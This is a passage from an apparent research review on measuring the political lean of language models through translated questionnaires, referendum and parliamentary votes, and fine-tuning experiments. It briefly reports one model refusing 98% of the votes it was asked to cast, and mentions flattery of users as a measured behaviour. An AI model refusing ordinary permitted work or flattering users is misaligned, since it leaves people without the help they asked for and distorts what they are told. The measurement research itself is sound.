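If the anchors are 0.6 units harder in Swahili and another item is 2.0 units harder, that item has differential item functioning (DIF) of 1.4. A model that would have a 50% chance of answering the item correctly given only the general difficulty of Swahili has about a 20% chance once the DIF is included. The researchers tested each difference for significance and limited the expected share of false alarms to 5%.

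On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the MMLU items were flagged. Rates were highest for Swahili, at 63% and 69%. Over all items, the typical shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. If translation changes the relative difficulty of so many mathematics problems, there is little reason to assume that it leaves statements about welfare or national identity unaffected. This is only an analogy, because a model can fail a translated mathematics problem by misreading it, while a political statement has no correct answer.

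Dhar and colleagues tested only the difficulties, which correspond to intercepts. The slopes, which correspond to loadings, varied so much across languages that they could not find a set of stable items to use as anchors. Slope estimates are also noisier, but within one language, estimates from separate halves of the models agreed well. This suggests that metric invariance fails on these benchmarks too.

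To adapt this procedure to political questionnaires, researchers would need to give each item three thresholds instead of one difficulty. They would also need models that differ enough in their politics. Ability benchmarks already have enough variation because some models are much better than others, but nearly all chat models lean left. Adding base models and models trained to lean right would help, provided the researchers checked that these models did not respond to the items in unusual ways.

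Each language should have at least two independent translations. An item that shows DIF in only one translation probably has a translation problem. DIF in both would point to the language itself, or to something in the English original that does not translate. The anchors would need support from evidence other than the models' answers, such as bilingual people's answers to both versions of each statement.

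The number of answers required would not be an obstacle. The study would need about 134,000, far fewer than the roughly 800,000 that Han and Liu collected, if it gave 180 models the 62 statements of the Political Compass in one English and two Spanish versions, with four runs of each.

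## Whether different questionnaires and concrete decisions agree

An invariance test compares answers to the same questionnaire under different conditions, so it cannot show whether the score is closely related to politics outside that questionnaire. If the economic axis of the Political Compass reflects an economic outlook, other economic questionnaires should rank models similarly, and the scores should help predict how models vote on a tax bill.

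### Three questionnaires and 26 models

The questionnaires agree well on whether a model leans left or right. In Rozado's 2024 study, models scored left of centre on most of the 11 political tests. Törnberg and Schimmel found that all six of their models leaned left on the Political Compass, on a 25-item political typology from the Pew Research Center and on Pew's 1,540 survey items. Sakhawat and colleagues gave 26 models the Political Compass, SapplyValues and 8values ten times each, and 25 of the models scored on the economic left on all three.

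Agreement on direction is limited evidence that two questionnaires measure the same thing, because they can agree on the direction of every model while ranking the models in unrelated orders. For example, both could place every model somewhere between -6 and -1, with no relation between the two sets of scores. Agreement on ranking is a harder test, and agreement on position is harder still because the questionnaires would also need the same zero and the same unit.

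The ranking agrees only moderately. In this table, a higher equality score on 8values means further left:

| Model | Political Compass, economic | SapplyValues, economic | 8values, equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | -6.5 | -3.7 | 67% |
| GPT-5 | -5.4 | -2.0 | 76% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | -4.6 | -1.7 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | -2.8 | -2.9 | 68% |
| Command R | -1.4 | -2.8 | 58% |
| Grok 4 | -0.4 | +1.5 | 48% |

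GPT-5 is 2.6 points to the left of GPT-4o on the Political Compass but 0.9 points to its right on SapplyValues, a gap of about four standard errors. Across all 26 models, the published averages on these two economic axes have a correlation of 0.53 (0.40 for ranks), compared with 0.71 between the Political Compass and 8values. Without Grok 4, the Political Compass's correlation with SapplyValues falls to 0.37 and its correlation with 8values to 0.60. Variation between runs can't explain the disagreement, because averaging ten runs removes nearly all of that variation.

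Sakhawat and colleagues report much higher correlations, 0.91 and 0.92. The p-values are consistent with 70 observations, which suggests the correlations come from the separate test of seven models under ten wordings. In that test, Grok 4.1 Fast scored +3.0 on the Political Compass's economic axis, while the other six models scored between -6.3 and -2.5. Grok accounts for almost three quarters of the variance between the seven models on that axis, and one outlier like this can produce a high correlation almost by itself.

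The Political Compass's social axis puts 25 of the 26 models on the libertarian side, but the SapplyValues authority axis puts 21 of them on the authoritarian side. GPT-5 scores -6.1 on the first and +1.7 on the second. The two axes are almost uncorrelated (0.05), whereas the Political Compass's social score correlates at -0.64 with the SapplyValues score for cultural progressivism. Models that look libertarian on the Political Compass therefore tend to be culturally progressive, but need not oppose state authority. The claim that models are "libertarian" depends heavily on the questionnaire, unlike the claim about their economics.

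### Agreement for the wrong reason

Two questionnaires can also agree because they share a source of error. Suppose each score is the sum of a trait *t*, a shared influence *s* and an error of its own, all unrelated to one another. The correlation between the scores is

(Var *t* + Var *s*) / (Var *t* + Var *s* + Var *e*).

Scores on two questionnaires can correlate strongly even if the trait they are meant to measure explains little of either score. Suppose each score is the sum of three independent parts, with variance 1 from the trait, 2 from another influence that affects both questionnaires, and 1 from error specific to that questionnaire. The correlation is then 0.75, although the trait accounts for only a quarter of the variance in each score. The other shared influence could be a habit of agreeing with statements or a preference for whichever answer sounds kinder.

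Psychologists look for shared influences by comparing correlations between traits and between methods. Sakhawat and colleagues did this with their test of different wordings:

| Scores compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same trait, different questionnaires | 0.82 |
| Different traits, same questionnaire | 0.34 |
| Different traits, different questionnaires | 0.18 |

The first figure is by far the highest, as expected if the questionnaires measure distinct traits. The gap between 0.34 and 0.18 suggests that each questionnaire also affects the scores in its own way. But all three measure agreement with short political statements, so comparing them can't reveal any effect of that format.

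The apparent identity of the person asking may affect answers to every questionnaire. Törnberg and Schimmel kept the questions and answer options the same and changed only what the prompt revealed about the asker. When the prompt presented the asker as a conservative Republican, the answers shifted a great deal. If models treat anyone who sends them a political questionnaire as a probably left-leaning researcher, their answers will lean in a similar way on every questionnaire. A task that does not look like a survey might reveal this problem, but adding a twelfth questionnaire to Rozado's eleven would not.

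### Swiss referenda

Barmettler's *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared a questionnaire with votes on actual legislation. Barmettler gave 66 models the 75 questions of Smartvote's 2023 edition, which 184 elected members of the Swiss National Council had also answered. Nine leading models then voted on 48 national referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026, using summaries from the official voter booklets. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to cast 98% of its votes in the main test, which left eight models.

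For each model, Barmettler calculated the correlation between its agreement with six parties and their order from left to right. A correlation of -1 would mean that agreement falls steadily towards the right.

| | Smartvote | Referenda |
|---|---|---|
| Answer options | four, from yes to no | yes or no |
| Average correlation, eight models | -0.77 | +0.34 |
| Agreement with the Social Democrats minus agreement with the Centre party | +4 points | -22 points |

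All eight correlations moved in the same direction. The models usually agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens on Smartvote, but five of the eight agreed most with the Centre party, Die Mitte, on the referenda.

Part of the change may come from the scoring. Smartvote agreement is 100% minus the average squared difference between the model's answer and those of a party's members, so disagreement within a party lowers it. Yes counts as 100, "rather yes" as 75 and no as 0. A model that answers "rather yes" has 94% agreement with a party whose members all say yes, but 69% with one whose members split evenly between yes and no. In a referendum, the divided party issues one recommendation, which the model can match completely. If the Centre's members disagree more than the Social Democrats' do, Smartvote agreement understates how close the models are to the Centre. On Barmettler's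 map of the Smartvote answers, which uses principal components, the average model is nearest the Green Liberals and the Centre.

Some models also strongly tended to vote no. Grok 4.20 voted yes on three of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on eight. A model that rejects nearly everything will agree most with the parties that recommend no most often, and Barmettler notes that Swiss left-wing parties disproportionately recommend change. As with unbalanced keying, the remedy is to compare the share of yes votes on progressive proposals with the share on conservative ones. These shares are 9% and 6% for Grok, and 22% and 12% for Mistral. Both differences point slightly to the left, but with 23 progressive and 17 conservative proposals, they could easily be due to chance.

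The other six models voted yes on between 45% and 65% of the proposals, so a habit of saying no cannot explain their results, but memory of the outcomes might. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 97.9% of the referenda, and the outcomes were probably in its training text. Remembering them could explain the move towards the centre, although Barmettler argues that it could not. A model that reproduced every outcome would agree with each party exactly as often as that party won, and parties in the centre tend to win more often than those at either end. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the public for votes held after a model's release, but only eight such votes were available for the two models whose figures he gives.

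Barmettler favours the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but answer more cautiously when shown a specific bill and its costs. If so, Smartvote measures support for a policy aim, the referenda measure willingness to change the law, and neither has failed. People can also favour an aim but reject a particular bill. However, the two tests don't divide cleanly into abstract and concrete, because Smartvote includes questions as specific as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, with arguments for and against.

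For Grok and Mistral, the evidence favours the view that questionnaires and votes measure different constructs, since their votes depended so little on the political direction of the proposal. For the other models, the question is undecided. Barmettler also reports that a model's Smartvote position did not predict the direction of its referendum votes (a correlation of -0.25), but with eight models, a correlation would have had to exceed about 0.74 in either direction to be significant. The study gives good reason not to predict a model's votes from its questionnaire score, but much less reason to think that the questionnaire lean is an illusion.

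### Parliamentary motions

A larger set of concrete decisions produced the opposite result. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. The researchers removed the preambles, which often contain persuasive language, and asked only about the proposed action. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with the radical right. Rewording the instructions reversed some of the smaller models' votes but did not change this pattern. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and several with seven to nine billion parameters, all much less capable than those in the Swiss study.

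Chen and colleagues also placed models and parties on a common map. They used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties on economics and culture, and fitted a regression to predict these ratings from each party's votes. When they left a party out and predicted its ratings from the rest, the method recovered 81% to 97% of the variation. Using the Dutch votes, it gave the models economic scores of about 4 to 6 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). Their cultural scores were about 5 to 6, whereas the progressive parties score 1 to 2. The models therefore look clearly left-wing when their votes are scored as agreement with parties, but close to the centre when the same votes are used to place them on the map.

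A habit of voting yes could produce much of this. If left-wing parties support more motions than right-wing ones do, a model that supports nearly everything will agree most with the left. Similarly, in Switzerland, a model that rejected nearly everything agreed with the centre. In Spain, the models lie along a nearly straight diagonal on the map. Models that ignored the content and differed only in how often they voted yes would tend to form such a line, because the regression adds up the votes with fixed weights. The conflict between the Swiss and the parliamentary results could therefore come from opposite voting habits rather than different politics, though this does not prove that the agreement with the left is spurious.

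One of the experiments rules out voting habits as an explanation, because it compares each model with itself. Chen and colleagues told the models which party had proposed a motion and counted how often this changed the vote. Support generally fell when the named party was right-wing, such as the Dutch PVV or Spain's Vox, even though the motion's text was the same. The effect was especially strong for GPT-4o mini. These models evidently associate parties with approval or disapproval, which may influence their votes on motions whose origin they recognise.

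### Legislators, judges and voters

A moderate overall score can combine strong positions in opposite directions. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters. The models voted on 1,221 bills as members of the House of Representatives, ruled on Supreme Court cases as justices, and answered 46 questions from a large election survey as voters. The researchers then inferred positions from who voted with whom, as political scientists do for Congress.

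The models varied widely, and a single model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one topic and to the right of committed Republicans on another. Most were about as inconsistent as the median American voter, so inconsistency across topics doesn't show that a scale fails only for models. It limits what a single score can predict, because two models with the same average may disagree on most issues.

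Aldahoul and colleagues describe their estimates as specific to the assigned role. In their view, a model has a pattern of responses for each role and set of instructions, rather than a single underlying ideology. Their conclusions broadly held without the roles, which suggests that these patterns have much in common.

### What further training moves

Another kind of test is to change a model deliberately through further training and see which scores change with it. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* trained versions of GPT-4.1 on small, polite and narrow sets of answers. The economics sets had 200 questions, with answers that leaned right, leaned left or were balanced. The music sets had 100 questions about taste. Right-coded answers stated a preference for country music, left-coded ones for pop, indie and hip-hop, and neither mentioned parties or policies.

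The last column of the table shows how much closer a model's answers to 1,506 Pew questions are to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

| Training | Political Compass, economic | Political Compass, social | Closest party on Wahl-O-Mat | Closeness to Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | -8.4 | -8.1 | Greens | +0.047 |
| Economics, right | -4.0 | -6.6 | Greens | +0.008 |
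| Economics, right, in a chatty tone | +1.4 | -6.0 | FDP | -0.002 |
| Economics, balanced | -3.5 | -5.7 | Greens | +0.034 |
| Economics, left | -10.0 | -9.5 | Die Linke | +0.072 |
| Music, right | +3.4 | +6.1 | AfD | -0.058 |
| Music, left | -9.6 | -8.8 | Die Linke | +0.076 |

No version's further training included any of these questionnaires, yet the Political Compass's economic axis and the Pew items put the seven versions in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93). Questionnaires agree far less across commercial models, but those models also differ much less from one another. Answers about country music moved GPT-4.1 from the German Greens to the far-right AfD, so something in the model must connect these subjects. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) identified artificial neurons that influence political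 stance across many topics, and others that influence it on only one.

A shift in scores after training is weak evidence of a single trait, since Kamal and colleagues found that training on non-political text also shifts Political Compass scores. It is stronger evidence that left and right training data had opposite effects and that answers to neutral control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. But several details do not fit a single trait.

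Training on the balanced economics answers moved the Political Compass score by 4.9 points, slightly more than training on the right-leaning answers did (4.4). On the Pew items, the balanced answers produced only a third as large a shift as the right-leaning ones. If training had changed a single trait, and each questionnaire had a fixed loading on it, the ratio of the two shifts would be the same on both questionnaires. Some of the mismatch may come from scoring only the most likely option on the Political Compass, which can magnify small changes. The paper's explanation is that balanced economics is still to the right of a model that starts so far left.

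Training may also pull answers towards the middle whatever its content. In a repetition with Gemma 3 12B, scored from 0 (right) to 1 (left), the untrained model averaged 0.58. Training on right-leaning economics moved the average right by 0.039, and balanced economics moved it right by 0.060. Accurate advice about food safety moved it right by 0.032, almost as much as the right-leaning economics. Left-leaning economics moved it left by 0.087, away from the middle. A general pull towards the middle can't explain that shift, so for this model only the leftward shift is clear evidence of political generalisation.

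The training also affected how GPT-4.1 chose between left and right as literal directions. On questions such as which way to turn at a fork, it chose right 45% of the time before training, 49% after training on right-leaning economics and 36% after training on left-leaning economics. Because these choices have nothing to do with economics, the shift suggests that some of the generalisation follows associations between words.

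Ordinary instruction tuning can also move two scores in opposite directions even when they are positively correlated across models. Among the 26 models tested, those with more progressive scores also tended to have more libertarian ones. But the two Llama 3 models that instruction tuning moved away from the libertarian end of the Political Compass moved towards the progressive end of SapplyValues, by 2.2 and 5.9 points.

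These experiments support the idea that models learn a left-right association, which training can push in either direction. They are weaker evidence that commercial models without this added training differ along the same dimension. A direct test would estimate each item's loading from a large set of existing models, then check whether training shifts answers to the items in proportion to those loadings.

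### Scores and behaviour

Agreement between questionnaires matters less if none of them predicts what models do. Jung and colleagues tested this for scales of sexism, racism and morality in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* Scores on the scales did not match the models' behaviour on related tasks, and some correlations were negative. Attitudes to race and gender are close to the social items of political questionnaires, so the result gives serious reason to doubt that those items predict behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about items on taxes and regulation.

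Sakhawat and colleagues had their 26 models rate the political bias of 1,063 news articles, from far left to far right, and compared the ratings with published labels for the news outlets. The models' political scores did not significantly predict their errors. However, with 26 models, a correlation had to exceed about 0.39 to be significant, and the labels describe outlets rather than individual articles. A left-leaning model might also be able to recognise a right-wing article.

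Persuasion is closer to what worries people about political bias. In an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, American voters discussed a policy with a model. When the researchers instructed the model to argue for one side, voters' attitudes moved more than ten percentage points further than in conversations without such an instruction. In the conversations without one, the researchers detected no movement towards the model's measured position, and the study was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect they had decided in advance would matter.

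Narrower questions may predict behaviour better than broad scales. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* compared the self-reports of 11 models with their behaviour on four tasks. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers about attitudes and intentions towards a particular action, based on the theory of planned behaviour, matched behaviour about as well as they do in people. Big Five personality scores did not. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the match persisted for implicit bias, which comes from training, but broke down for flattery of the user, which depends strongly on the prompt. Giving a model a persona made its self-reports more consistent but did not make its behaviour match them.

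If politics works the same way, a model's answer about a carbon tax should predict its later text on carbon taxes better than its economic coordinate does, but only where the user's opinions do not dominate the reply. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. Situational judgement tests, which present a concrete situation instead of a general statement, would be a suitable format. *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry, 2026) turned established questionnaires into such tests. A political version could describe a user who wants help with a letter to a council about rent control, and record what the model advises.
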